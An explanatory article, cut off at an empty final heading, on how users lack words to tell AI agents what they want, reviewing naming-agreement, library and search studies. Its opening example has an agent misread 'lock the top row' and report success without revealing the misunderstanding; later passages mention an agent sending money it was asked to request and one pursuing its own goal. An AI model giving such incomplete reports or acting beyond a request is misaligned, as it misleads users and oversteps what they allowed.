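# When Users Lack the Words to Tell an AI Agent What They Want

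## What is a vocabulary gap between a user and an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software, for example to edit files, send messages or fill in forms. People direct it in ordinary language. A vocabulary gap is the difference between the words a person has and the words they would need to tell the agent what they want.

Suppose a shop owner keeps 900 orders in a spreadsheet, with the column headings in the first row, and asks an agent to "lock the top row". He wants the headings to stay on the screen while he scrolls, which spreadsheet programs call freezing panes. The agent instead protects the cells so that nobody can edit the headings. It then reports that the top row is locked, which is true but doesn't show him that it misunderstood. His request could also have meant that the row should repeat at the top of every printed page.

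His word, "lock", was reasonable. Microsoft's Excel help pages use it for both keeping a row in view, in *Freeze panes to lock rows and columns*, and preventing edits, in *Lock cells to protect them in Excel*. The agent's reading can also do more damage than it seems to, because protecting a sheet makes every cell uneditable by default, according to Microsoft's *Lock or unlock specific areas of a protected worksheet*. If the agent doesn't unlock the cells that should stay editable, the shop owner can't edit any of the 900 orders.

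A user's *intent* is the outcome they would accept as what they wanted, whether or not they can describe it. Their *request* is the words they give the agent. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) defines intent in much the same way, as what has to be true of the system's result for the user's wish to count as fulfilled. It adds that a user may recognise a satisfactory outcome without being able to state what makes it so. On this definition, a user who struggles to describe what they want can have an intent as definite as anyone else's.

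A request is *underspecified* when, with the available context, it fits several different outcomes and only some of them match the user's intent. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses context to separate underspecification from ambiguity. Ambiguity is a property of the language, while the same request can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. If the shop owner had complained a minute earlier about losing sight of his headings, the only sensible reading of "lock the top row" would have been to keep it visible while he scrolled. If he had complained about an assistant who kept typing over them, it would have been to protect the row from edits. The paper counts a request as underspecified when it doesn't fix the sequence of actions. The definition used here is a little more lenient because it counts outcomes,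 and an agent can often reach the same outcome by several routes that the user has no reason to choose between.

### Three forms of the gap

The shop owner's problem is a *mismatched word*. The user has a word for the thing, but the system uses a different word for it or takes the user's word to mean something else. For example, someone who asks for a "smaller" photo may want a file small enough to email, but get back a picture the size of a stamp. Such mismatches are common because two people naming the same thing independently rarely choose the same word. Search engine researchers often use "vocabulary gap" to mean only this kind of mismatch.

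With a *missing word*, the user knows what they want and could recognise it, but has no term for it. For example, a student wants the references in an essay to look as they do in books, with the first line of each entry at the margin and the rest indented. If the student doesn't know the term "hanging indent", they have to describe the layout or show an example from a book.

In a *missing distinction*, the user does not know that there are several options, so it does not occur to them to specify one. For example, image files come in two kinds, one that stores a grid of coloured dots and one that stores shapes and scales to any size. A café owner who does not know this asks an agent for a logo, likes what appears on the screen and sends it to a sign maker. The file stores a grid of dots, so the logo blurs when it is enlarged to two metres across. The café owner never searched for a word for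 the other kind of file because they did not know there was a choice.

These forms probably show up differently in a request. A user who is missing a word tends to give a roundabout description, and a careful listener can notice that they are searching for the word. A user with a mismatched word writes a short, confident sentence, and a missing distinction doesn't show in the request. In the last two cases the request looks complete to the user, who therefore has no reason to check how the agent interpreted it.

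### Delegation and disregard

Every request leaves some details open, and usually that is harmless. The shop owner did not say whether a thin line should mark the edge of the frozen row, because he does not care. Leaving a detail to someone else's judgement is delegation, not a vocabulary gap. A rough test is to imagine showing the user the alternatives. A user with a vocabulary gap would pick one and reject the others, while a user who was delegating would have no preference.

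Ram and colleagues build this difference into a taxonomy of how AI systems treat intent, which they derived from philosophical work on intention and applied to 198 papers. It has six facets: the level at which the user pitches the intent, how directly they express it, who shapes it, how long the system carries it forward, how committed the user is to it, and what the design presupposes about details that the user did not specify. They call the last of these facets Gap, and give it three values:

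- *Underconstrained*: any reasonable choice will satisfy the user.
- *Underexpressed*: the user has a definite answer and has not conveyed it. Their example is a parent who knows exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but cannot state the criteria to a monitoring system.
- *Indeterminate*: no answer exists yet, but the user is not indifferent, and forms a preference on meeting the alternatives.

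Mismatched words and missing words both count as underexpressed, but missing distinctions are harder to classify. Ram and colleagues define a case as underconstrained when any reasonable choice will do, but when they describe actual systems, they also include details that users left open "without considering it". The café owner had never considered file formats but still cared very much that the sign was blurred. If someone hasn't thought about a choice, that is poor evidence that they don't care about the result, and a system that treats the two alike will fill in a default without telling the user.

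The taxonomy also shows where designers have put their effort. When a detail is indeterminate because the user is undecided, systems mostly offer a range of candidates. When a request is underconstrained, they mostly break it into settings with sensible defaults, and when the intent is underexpressed, they mostly suggest an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct. Indeterminate and underconstrained details account for a large part of the papers, so designers have worked less on recovering an intent that the user already has but cannot express. Some of this imbalance arises because Ram and colleagues included only open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, where people often start without a settled aim. They also coded what each design presupposes about users' intent, because a paper about a system does not reveal what its users had in mind.

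A different failure occurs when the request is clear but the agent does something else. She and colleagues give the case of a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and finds that it has sent Daniel the money. They contrast this with a user who tells the agent to "handle" a request, which leads it to pay overdue tickets. Better wording would have helped only the second user. It also wouldn't help if an agent understood a request but ignored it to pursue another goal, because that problem comes from the agent's aims rather than the user's vocabulary.

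### Needs that people cannot yet state

Librarians faced the same difficulty long before AI agents existed. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), the library director Robert Taylor described four levels that a question passes through on its way to the person who might answer it. The shop owner's request fits these levels well.

| Taylor's level | What the person has | The shop owner |
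|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A vague dissatisfaction, probably impossible to put into words | Irritation, somewhere around row 300 |
| Conscious need | A mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision, likely to come out as rambling | "I keep having to go back up to see which column is which" |
| Formalized need | A concrete, rational statement of the question | "I want to see the headings wherever I am in the list" |
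| Compromised need | The question, recast to suit what the system can deliver | "Lock the top row" |

Taylor offers these levels only as convenient points along a continuum. He observes that inquirers, unless they know the librarian well, tend to start with the compromised question. They phrase it in positive, well-defined terms and sometimes name the item they expect to receive. A skilled librarian works back with them to the formalized need, and if possible to the conscious one, before planning a search. The shop owner would have done better with his plain statement about headings than with the technical-sounding command he chose.

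One of the librarians Taylor interviewed recalled a man who wanted something on "contact terminals". The librarian suggested the spring terminals that go into jacks, then soldered ones. The man rejected both and explained that he meant the wrapped type. This took a few minutes. The librarian credited practical experience in radio engineering for being able to picture and name the candidates.

The evidence for this is slight. Taylor's interviews ran to sixty or ninety minutes each, but he noted that nobody had quantitative data on the process, and he had taken the four levels from earlier work, so they are more a way of describing the problem than a finding about it. The levels are still in use, and Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024) apply them to language models in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*. They write that traditional search systems typically support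 only formalized and compromised needs. In a list they call speculative, they say they believe systems built on language models could support all four levels.

Nicholas Belkin, an information scientist in London, made a stronger claim. In 1980 he proposed that a person looking for information is in an "anomalous state of knowledge". They recognise that their knowledge of a topic is inadequate, and for that reason they generally cannot specify what would put it right. *ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) used this idea to criticise the principle behind the search systems of the day, which it called best match: take the user's query and return the text that most closely resembles it. Best match assumes that users can specify precisely the information they require. It also assumes that a query resembles the document that would answer it, although a document's author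 writes down what they know, while the user is trying to express what they do not know.

Belkin and colleagues proposed that an interviewer ask people to describe their problem instead of specifying what they wanted. A program would turn the description into a network of associated words, which a system could use to choose how to search. Of the thirty-five subjects in the design study, the researchers judged that only two had a state of knowledge for which best match was intuitively appropriate. This figure deserves less weight than their argument because the sample was small and the researchers relied on their own judgement.

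The argument does not cover every vocabulary gap. The shop owner's state of knowledge is not anomalous, because he knows exactly what he wants and has picked a word with two uses. Belkin's account also starts from an anomaly that the user has recognised, but the café owner recognised none until the sign went up. People go to a library because they know they are missing something, but they often instruct an agent without knowing that they are missing anything.

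*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) extends earlier work on interfaces, much of it by Donald Norman, to language models. That work described a "gulf of execution" between what a user intends and the actions a system makes available, and a "gulf of evaluation" between the output and the user's understanding of it. A language model accepts any sentence, which narrows the gulf of execution, but the user has to foresee what the model could produce and what to tell it. The paper calls this the gulf of envisioning and divides it into three gaps: not knowing what the task should be (the capability gap), how to instruct the model (the instruction gap), and what to expect of the output (the intentionality gap). Someone who asks for a toast to a friend without mentioning the retirement party, the five-minute limit and the golf could have any of these gaps. Mismatched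 and missing words belong to the instruction gap, while a missing distinction also contributes to the other two.

The account is theoretical, and Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate it by analysing three existing interfaces. Models have improved since then, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge that calls for both easier ways to guide a model and models that understand their users better.

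### Why an agent raises the stakes

A search engine can still help a user who types the wrong word. Aliannejadi and colleagues point out that web search engines diversify their top results to cover several interpretations of a query, while a generative system usually gives a single answer. If the shop owner had typed "lock top row" into a search engine, he would probably have seen a page about freezing panes next to one about protecting cells, and recognised the one he wanted. Users can make that choice in a few seconds, and may learn the right term for next time.

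When a chatbot gives a single answer, the user still has to carry it out and can spot a misunderstanding first. Reading instructions for protecting a sheet, the shop owner might notice that they never mention scrolling. An agent acts on the request itself, so the user loses that chance to check. It chooses an interpretation, often by assuming what the user meant, and then builds further steps on the result. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to lock the top row, sort the orders by date and email the file to four suppliers, who are to type in their delivery dates. If the agent protects the whole sheet, the suppliers can't type anything, and he learns of the mistake from their replies. She and colleagues stress that an agent, unlike a chatbot, can transfer money, send emails or modify files, sometimes irreversibly, without the user immediately realising it.

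Users also have trouble catching the error by inspecting the result. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that people who state only a goal, without the planning they would have done to perform the task themselves, have no internal benchmark for judging the output. The shop owner can at least check by scrolling down. When the headings vanish, he will ask again in other words, and this time the agent may freeze the panes. If it does, he will have what he wanted and think no more about it, but the protection from the first attempt will still be on the sheet. Some months later, a new employee will try to correct a heading and find it locked, and nobody still working there will know why.

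## How often do two people choose the same word for the same thing?

The shop owner said "lock" for what spreadsheet programs call freezing. Another owner might have said "pin", "fix" or "hold". Many computer systems in the early 1980s responded only to particular commands and keywords, and a user who typed a different word got nothing useful back. In *Statistical Semantics*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1983) at Bell Laboratories found that two people picked at random used the same word for the same thing only 10 to 20 percent of the time.

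### What the participants did

The figure comes from four sets of data, which the researchers had collected in quite different ways.

- *Text editing.* Forty-eight secretarial and high school students looked at text that an author had marked for correction and wrote instructions for another typist. There were 25 kinds of edit: five operations (insert, delete, replace, move, transpose), each applied to blanks, characters, words, lines and paragraphs. Each kind came up twice. The researchers kept only the main verb of each instruction.
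- *Common objects.* At New York University, 337 students described 50 items, such as a robin, a calculator and Lucille Ball, so that another person or a computer could guess them. They could not use the item's own name. The researchers kept the first meaningful word.
- *Swap-and-sale items.* Thirty New Jersey homemakers sorted goods from a staff bulletin board into categories by completing sentences of the form "All ___ are ___". There were 64 items, and each person worked on 32. The researchers kept the narrowest category.
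- *Recipes.* Twenty-four cooks chose keywords for 188 main-course recipes, which took each of them between five and ten hours. Eight taught cooking classes, and the rest were local homemakers, eight of them fairly accomplished cooks by their own account and eight of them novices. The researchers kept the first keyword, as the most important.

Only the text-editing task is much like telling a computer what to do. The common-object task differs from the others because the students had to avoid the obvious word. Its figures show how people begin a description, and two students free to write "robin" would surely have agreed more often. Furnas and colleagues wanted varied tasks because they reasoned that a result that held for such different material would probably hold for most other material too.

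### The repeat rate

Their main measure was the repeat rate, the probability that two people, naming the same thing independently, choose the same word. Suppose ten people describe the same deletion. Four write "omit", three "delete", two "remove" and one "cross out". Pick one of the ten answers and then one of the remaining nine, which you can do in 10 × 9 = 90 ways. Both answers are "omit" in 4 × 3 = 12 of these, "delete" in 3 × 2 = 6 and "remove" in 2 × 1 = 2. The one "cross out" has nothing to match. That makes 20 matches in 90, a repeat rate of 0.22. If *n* people use a given word and *N* people answer altogether, the formula is:

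repeat rate = (sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all the words) ÷ *N*(*N* − 1)

The probability that two people chose the same word for an object, averaged across objects, ranged from .07 for the five editing operations to .18 for the recipes.

A designer may simply think up a command name, which Furnas and colleagues called the armchair method. The designer is then in effect one more participant, so the chance that a user's first word matches the name is also the repeat rate. In the text editor used at Bell Laboratories, the command for 24 of the 25 kinds of edit was not the word that participants used most. Few of them wrote "delete", for example, and the most common word was "omit".

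Even the same person often chose different verbs for the same kind of edit. Each kind appeared twice, and the probability that a participant used the same verb both times was only .34.

Asking experts did not help either. Expert cooks choosing keywords for other experts matched one another 11 percent of the time, while novices choosing for novices matched 32 percent of the time. Experts choosing for novices matched the novices' own words 21 percent of the time, less often than other novices did. Each group had only four cooks, so the exact figures mean little, but they don't support the usual practice of having specialists write the index. The experts also used the most varied vocabulary, with 303 different words compared with the novices' 252.

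### Why no single name is good enough

A designer could instead survey users and adopt the most popular word. This roughly doubles the success rate, but it cannot do much more, for a reason that takes only a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of people who use the most popular word. The chance that two people both choose it is *p* × *p*. That is only one of the ways in which two people can match, so it can't be larger than the repeat rate, and *p* can't be larger than the repeat rate's square root. In the example the square root of 0.22 is 0.47, and "omit" has a share of 0.40. (The rule is exact for a whole population, while a sample of ten gives only a rough estimate.)

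A designer can calculate this ceiling from how often two people choose the same word, without knowing which words they choose. For the Bell Laboratories data, it lies between 27 and 42 percent. The best names in the data fell short of it, because a name reaches the ceiling only if the people who don't choose it all choose different words from one another.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeed under four designs. Where there is a range, the researchers got the lower figure by choosing the names or meanings using half of the answers and testing them on the other half. They got the upper figure by using the same answers for both choosing and testing, which overstates the design's success rate.

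| Data | Designer's own word | Best single name | Every word recognised, one guess | Every word recognised, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, 5 operations | 7 | 15–16 | 49–54 | 83–88 |
| Editing, 25 kinds of edit | 11 | 19–22 | 18–26 | 40–53 |
| Common objects | 12 | 26–28 | 43–69 | 58–88 |
| Swap-and-sale items | 14 | 26–34 | 35–81 | 47–96 |
| Recipes | 18 | 31–36 | 13–25 | 26–46 |

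Accepting several names, or aliases, for each thing raises the success rate. With the three most popular names per object, it reaches 37 to 67 percent, depending on the data and the method of estimation. After that, each extra name adds less. For the common objects, even fifteen names apiece would miss 20 to 40 percent of attempts, because people use a few words very often and many words (more than 340 in that set) only once.

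Command names usually also have to be distinct, which makes matches even rarer. The best single name for a recipe matches about 31 percent of people's attempts to name it if several recipes can share that name, but only about 11 percent if each recipe needs a different name.

The best design Furnas and colleagues found starts from the users' words rather than from the objects. It stores every word that people have used, along with what they meant by it, and offers the user the three most likely candidates. They assumed that the user would always pick correctly from this list. The scores of 58 to 88 percent for common objects, where there were fifty to choose from, are more impressive than the high score for the five editing operations, where three guesses cover most of the possibilities.

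*The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), by the same researchers, extended the work to five domains. In every one, two people chose the same word for the same thing less than 20 percent of the time. The paper estimated that a designer's favourite word fails 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations, and found that rich lists of aliases could improve success three to five times.

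This causes less trouble in a small system that people use every day, because they learn the commands. In related experiments at Bell Laboratories, even random, unrelated words used as command names did little harm to beginners learning a small text editor. The difficulty is greatest for people who use a large system only occasionally and have to guess.

### Librarians and programmers

*Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access* (Bates, 1996) reports similar results from libraries. In one study, 340 library students suggested subject headings for six books and produced an average of 62 different headings per book. The easiest was *The Complete Dog Book*, for which the correct heading was "Dogs". By Bates's calculation, the most popular heading for each book averaged 29 percent of the suggestions, close to the Bell Laboratories figures for a best single name. In another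 study, pairs of experienced searchers worked on identical queries, and their search terms matched in only 1.5 percent of 800 comparisons.

She explains that people are surprised by such figures because they don't notice the variation in conversation. One person says "forest", the other says "woods", and both carry on. Furnas and colleagues made the related point that designers think of only one or two names for a thing and so overrate how obvious their own choice is.

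Programmers invent names all day, so they suit a modern version of the experiment. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, gave students and professional developers short scenarios, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and asked them to name the variables and functions a program would need. The median probability that two of them would choose the same name was 6.9 percent. That is probably too high, because the formula they used counts each person's answer as matching itself, which inflates the result in a small sample. For a function that calculates how many ice cream sandwiches a shop can make, 47 people gave 44 different names, and only three pairs agreed. The published probability is 2.4 percent, but the Bell Laboratories formula gives 0.3 percent. The same correction would lower the median to between 4 and 5 percent.

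These names consist of several words, so people can differ over what to mention as well as how to say it. When naming the largest number of benefit points a customer could earn in a month, some developers mentioned the month and others left it out. Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, repeated the work with real code whose names they had replaced with single letters, and again found that two developers seldom chose the same name. They sort the ideas in a name into universal ones, which nearly everyone includes, alternative ones, on which people take different views, and optional ones, which some people leave out. Requests to an agent must vary in the same way, with one shop owner mentioning scrolling, another headings, and a third neither.

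Most of the participants were native Hebrew speakers who program in English, so Feitelson and colleagues could test how far people borrow words they have just read. When the description was in English and contained the word "benefit", almost everyone put "benefit" in the name. When it was in Hebrew, people used "treat", "gift", "bonus" and several other words. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) addressed the same problem with non-verbal prompts, and median agreement fell to 4.9 percent. Laboratory figures for agreement may therefore be too high when the instructions contain a usable word.

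These averages hide large differences between things. Among the developers, the chance of a match ranged from about 2 percent for the sandwich function to 65 percent for the data structure that describes the maze, which nearly everyone called "maze". Psychologists call this property nameability, and *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) defines it, roughly, as the likelihood that two people will prefer the same label before they interact. A picture of a dog has high nameability, while a tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, usually has less. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) reports that both people and AI models did much better on some tangrams than on others when trying to pick them out from other people's descriptions. The difference between figures was sometimes larger than the difference between a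 person and a model.

### One word for several things

Two people can also use the same word to mean different things, as happened with "lock". In the text-editing study, participants wrote "change" 60 times for replacing text, 41 times for transposing it, 30 times each for inserting and moving it, and 22 times for deleting it. A system that receives "change" should therefore assume replacement, but it will be right only about one time in three. "Reverse" is far more informative, because participants used it 27 times and always for transposing.

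Furnas and colleagues measured a second repeat rate, the probability that two people who use the same word mean the same object. It was 62 percent for swap-and-sale items, 52 percent for common objects and only 13 percent for recipes, presumably because a word like "chicken" fits so many dishes. In every set, common words tended to be slightly less precise than rare ones. Objects that participants judged similar shared more of their names than objects paired at random. Everyday words are therefore often worst at separating the options a user most needs to tell apart.

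Readers rarely notice that a word has a second meaning. Feitelson and colleagues showed developers a function called "pay", which took a number of hours and an hourly rate. Forty-nine thought it calculated how much to pay, 36 thought it transferred the money, and one mentioned both possibilities. They also asked what "add" would do to the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6]. Seventy-eight people expected the sums 5, 7, 9, 23 expected one list of six numbers, and only four said it could be either.

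The case of "resize" is worse, because the disagreement came out only when people had to be specific. When asked what a function called "resize" would do to an image, given a number called "factor", most people said it would resize the image, 30 percent said it would enlarge it, and three people said it would shrink it. When asked for the line of code that sets the new width, 60 percent multiplied the old width by the factor, 22 percent made the width equal to the factor, and 5 percent divided the old width by the factor. For an image 800 pixels wide and a factor of 2, these give widths of 1,600, 2 and 400 pixels.

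Understanding a name is much easier than guessing it, and the developers understood most names that other people had chosen, even ones they would not have chosen themselves. But their agreement on the general meaning often hid different assumptions about the details, which an agent has to settle to carry out the task.

### What a language model changes

A keyword system can fail because the user's word is missing from its vocabulary, or because the word is there but the system picks the wrong meaning. Language models have largely eliminated the first problem. *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) remarks that nobody tests current models on vocabulary, probably because everyone assumes they would make no errors. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it is hard to dispute for everyday words. A model that reads "omit", "take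 out" or "cross out" beside a marked word will delete that word.

An agent can also supply the aliases when it has to use a system that still matches words literally. In 1996 Bates ran sixteen searches about free speech on the Internet, combining phrases such as "First Amendment" and "intellectual freedom" with words such as "Web" and "cyberspace". The first ten results from each search, 160 in all, included 138 different entries. Someone who ran only one of the searches would have missed nearly everything the other fifteen found. An agent can try all sixteen without being told that they mean the same thing.

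This removes much, but not all, of the mismatch that the Bell Laboratories studies measured. The upper figures in the "every word recognised" columns are for a system that stores every word users will type and how often each word refers to each object. With one guess, such a system still picks the right one of the 25 kinds of edit no more than about 26 percent of the time, and the right recipe no more than 25 percent. In the 1983 paper, Furnas and colleagues pointed out that no cleverer analysis of the same single words could do better. The remaining errors come from differences in how people use words, and even a system with complete data on those differences cannot determine what a particular user means. Doing better requires different input, such as more words or a dialogue, or users who have learned the system's terms.

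Those percentages do not apply to language models, which seldom have to work from a single word, but the argument still does. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask an agent to lock the top row, 70 want it to stay in view and 30 want to prevent edits. If the agent has no other information, its best policy is to freeze the row every time, and it will fail 30 people. A model with a better command of English would fail the same 30. Context would help, such as the shop owner's complaint about losing sight of his headings.

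The common-object study shows that a fuller description can identify an object more reliably than a single word. Twenty-five people, most of them Bell Laboratories employees, each read 150 of the students' descriptions and guessed what the students had in mind. They had one guess per description and no list of candidates, and they were right about 80 percent of the time. The best possible one-word system would have been right at most 69 percent of the time, even with the list.

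The descriptions averaged only eight words and typically fitted a whole set of things. Most named a broader category, sometimes with a few distinguishing features, and about a fifth gave examples, such as "Harley" and "Suzuki" for a motorcycle. Furnas and colleagues suspected that the guessers succeeded largely by knowing what people were likely to mean. For example, guessers told of a tall building in midtown Manhattan would say the Empire State Building.

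Language models can use both of these advantages, the fuller description and knowledge of what people usually want, and a current model would probably do at least as well as the 25 guessers. But relying on what is likely works against anyone who wants something less likely. For example, a person who meant the Chrysler Building gets the Empire State Building. In a guessing game, the describer can just say "no, the other one", but an agent may have booked the tickets before the user can correct it.

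The researchers forbade the item's name, so the students had to describe what they meant without it, much like the student who wanted a hanging indent. The 80 percent result is encouraging for people who lack a word, but they would probably do worse. These students knew the forbidden word and understood the thing well enough to choose the features that set it apart. A person who has never learned a term may not know which features matter.

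The studies did not examine missing distinctions. Furnas and colleagues deliberately left out users with no clear target, because it is hard to put people in that state reliably or to judge whether a system has satisfied them. The café owner had no trouble with the word "logo", and any model would have interpreted it correctly.

### Do people and models choose the same words?

No published study seems to have repeated the Bell Laboratories task with people and language models naming the same things. The closest is *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree" and compared their one-word answers with those of American undergraduates from about 2004. Across 20 categories, the most popular answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the models' tree answers and 31 percent of the students'.

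Parikh gave each model one vote in the 14 categories for which he had the full spread of human answers. The most common answer was the same for models and people in only five of them. Yet 92 percent of the models' votes went to something that at least one person had also said, so the models' answers fell mostly within the human range but covered very little of it. The comparison is loose because the students listed as many examples as they could and only their first counted, while a model gave just one. More importantly, the survey shows which example comes to mind, and people who answer "oak" and "maple" are naming different trees. Furnas and colleagues asked what people call a thing that is already in front of them.

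Studies of pictures come closer to answering that question. For *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) showed two small models 28,250 photographs and asked them to describe each in as few words as possible. One model used the dataset's everyday category word, such as "airplane", in 60 percent of its descriptions, and the other did so in 52 percent. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models agree well with people on the names of typical shades but diverge on the rest. Both studies are over a year old, and newer models may do better.

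Even when two language models choose the same name for something, people may not accept it. In *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026), two language models chose names for 28 concepts, each a group of items with shared properties. They made the same first choice for 16. Five human judges fully accepted 11 of those names and gave the other five low marks.

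Models are also far more consistent than people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which 19 models each expressed a probability in words five times for the same input. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 picked nearly the same word every time, while the least stable model used about three different words in five attempts. The typists at Bell Laboratories repeated their own verb only a third of the time. So if a user writes "remove" in one message and "take out" in the next, the new wording is weak evidence that they have changed their mind.

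Always using the same name for a thing does not help an agent match the user's word. The chance of a match is the share of users who prefer that name, and the square-root ceiling applies to that share whether a person or an agent chooses the name. This matters when an agent names things that its user will have to find again. Suppose it files the shop owner's unpaid bills in a folder called "Accounts payable". He will probably recognise the folder in a list, but if he searches for "bills" he may conclude that the agent has lost them.

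## Do people find the right words by trying again?

A search engine user who gets poor results can change the words and search again, which researchers call reformulation. This can close a vocabulary gap because the results contain words that the user did not have at the start. The user can notice a better term there and search for it.

*Lessons from the Journey* (Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues, 2014) gives a typical example from the logs of a popular search engine. A user typed "weak wireless signal" and clicked on nothing. They then tried "how to expand wifi range" and opened a page on the website of a shop that sells repeaters, devices that pick up a wireless signal and send it on. Their next query was "wifi repeater how to", and they had apparently learned the word "repeater" from the shop. After one more search, for a tutorial, they went back to plain words with "how to boost wifi signal"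 and opened a how-to article.

### Where the new words come from

Eickhoff and colleagues studied 26.4 million search sessions from February 2013. They checked whether each word a searcher added to a query had appeared in text that was just on the searcher's screen. About a quarter of the new words had appeared in the snippets, the short extracts under each result. Between 41 and 45 percent had appeared on a page that the searcher kept open for at least thirty seconds. About half had appeared in neither place. Searchers may already have known some of the words that appeared on their screens, so these shares probably overstate how many they learned there.

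The researchers also looked up the age at which native speakers usually learn each word, as a rough measure of how specialised a query was. Queries became more specialised during a session, especially when people were trying to learn something, and the increase carried over to later sessions on the same task. But reading made only a modest difference. In ordinary sessions, the next query was markedly more specialised 23 percent of the time after a long page visit, compared with 17 percent when the searcher had clicked on nothing.

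People change their queries in a few standard ways:

- *Narrowing* adds a constraint. *Automatic Taxonomy Extraction from Query Logs with no Additional Sources of Information* (2015) gives the example of "fish food" becoming "tropical fish food".
- *Broadening* removes a constraint, so that "Beckham Milan" becomes "Beckham", an example from *Towards an automated query modification assistant* (2011).
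- *Moving to another facet* keeps the topic but asks about a different side of it, as when "Beckham Milan" becomes "Beckham Madrid".
- *Substituting a term* keeps the meaning and changes the word, as when "lock top row" becomes "freeze top row".

A user with a mismatched word needs to replace it, but people seldom do. According to *Leveraging Cognitive Search Patterns to Enhance Automated Natural Language Retrieval Performance* (2020), 51 percent of modified queries moved to another facet, 29 percent were narrower and 16 percent were broader, which leaves less than 4 percent for synonyms. Someone who believes "lock" is the right word has no reason to replace it, and is more likely to keep it and add "Excel" or "spreadsheet".

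More than half of searchers reword at least one query during a search, according to research cited in *The Infinite Index* (2022). *Towards an automated query modification assistant* describes a study by Huang and Efthimiadis in which people most often clicked on a result after narrowing a query or replacing one of its terms. A click shows that a result looked promising, but a log doesn't record whether the searcher found what they wanted, so it is hard to say how often rewording helps.

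Eickhoff and colleagues review earlier work in which experts searching in their own field succeeded more often than novices. The experts also used different query terms, visited a wider range of sites and spent less time on each page. Novices who kept working on a subject gradually began to search like experts. Eickhoff and colleagues add that searchers seemed to learn most from pages whose vocabulary was slightly harder than their own. Such pages were not much more likely to appear at the top of the results than further down, so a novice may have to go through several unhelpful pages before finding a useful term they can understand.

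### Describing a thing without its name

Trying again is least reliable for people who don't know the right word and have to start with a description, as often happens with medical symptoms. In *Diagnose This If You Can*, Zuccon, Koopman and Palotti (2015) entered 26 lay descriptions of eight conditions, such as "white part of the eye turned green" for jaundice, into Google and Bing. Eight students and researchers without medical training judged whether each of the top ten results would help a searcher work out the medical term. On average, about three of the ten were highly useful. The first result was highly useful for only eight of the 26 descriptions on Google and six on Bing.

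Many of the useless pages contained the searcher's words but pointed to a different condition. "Yellow eyes" brought up an Amazon page for a book of that title, and "baldness in multiple spots" brought up a page about bald spots on cats. The book does little harm because it is obviously irrelevant, but a page about the wrong disease is worse because the searcher may pick up its terms and search for that disease next. Zuccon told QUT, his university, that people who get no clear answer either keep searching or take the wrong advice, and that someone with a bad head cold could end up worrying about their brain.

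The study was small and tested single queries, so it does not show how many people would have found the right term on a second or third try. Search technology has also changed, and a current language model would very probably suggest jaundice to someone who described yellow eyes.

In a "tip of the tongue" search, a person looks for something they have encountered before but cannot recall its name. In *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval*, Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) coded, sentence by sentence, 1,000 requests from a website where people describe half-remembered films for other users to identify. People described characters and scenes, as well as when and where they had seen the film. About 35 percent of the sentences expressed uncertainty. Some people listed searches that had already failed, such as looking through all of an actor's films.

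The researchers then ran 339 of these requests through a standard keyword search of 69,132 film plots from Wikipedia. The right film appeared in the top ten for 13 percent of the requests, and was not in the top thousand for 45 percent. The researchers expected removing the uncertain sentences to improve the results, but it made them slightly worse. For example, one person was unsure about remembering "electronic music", but the phrase still matched the plot of the right film.

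Newer systems do much better with such descriptions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which systems searched 6.4 million Wikipedia articles for the ones that matched 622 descriptions. To collect 150 of the descriptions, the organisers showed people pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films until they came to one they recognised but could not name. One participant described Jerry O'Connell as an actor from casino commercials who was also on a talk show with several women. For each description, a system scored 1 if it ranked the right article first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on. The better of two keyword baselines averaged 0.11 and the best system 0.63. Language models wrote 300 of the descriptions, so the scores only partly reflect how well systems handle what people remember.

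People can also solve these problems by searching patiently. For *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote 573 questions about things whose names they had struggled to recall. Other people, using a web browser, answered 98 percent correctly. A search engine alone scored 4 percent, and the best AI system of the time scored 56 percent. The human score is inflated, because the researchers discarded questions when the person answering neither found the answer nor accepted it afterwards. Many questions took more than ten minutes, and some more than twenty. Today's agents would probably score well above 56 percent.

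Specialists have the same trouble in their own field. *SciToT* (Fris, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 public requests for help finding a scientific paper again. Nearly all of them gave the research topic, but only about 20 percent included a technical term or phrase from the paper. About 30 percent mentioned earlier attempts to find it.

Someone who has forgotten a film's title can usually tell when to stop searching, because they recognize the title when they see it. A person with yellow eyes who has never heard of jaundice has to judge whether a page matches their symptoms, and can stop too early.

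### What the lawyers missed

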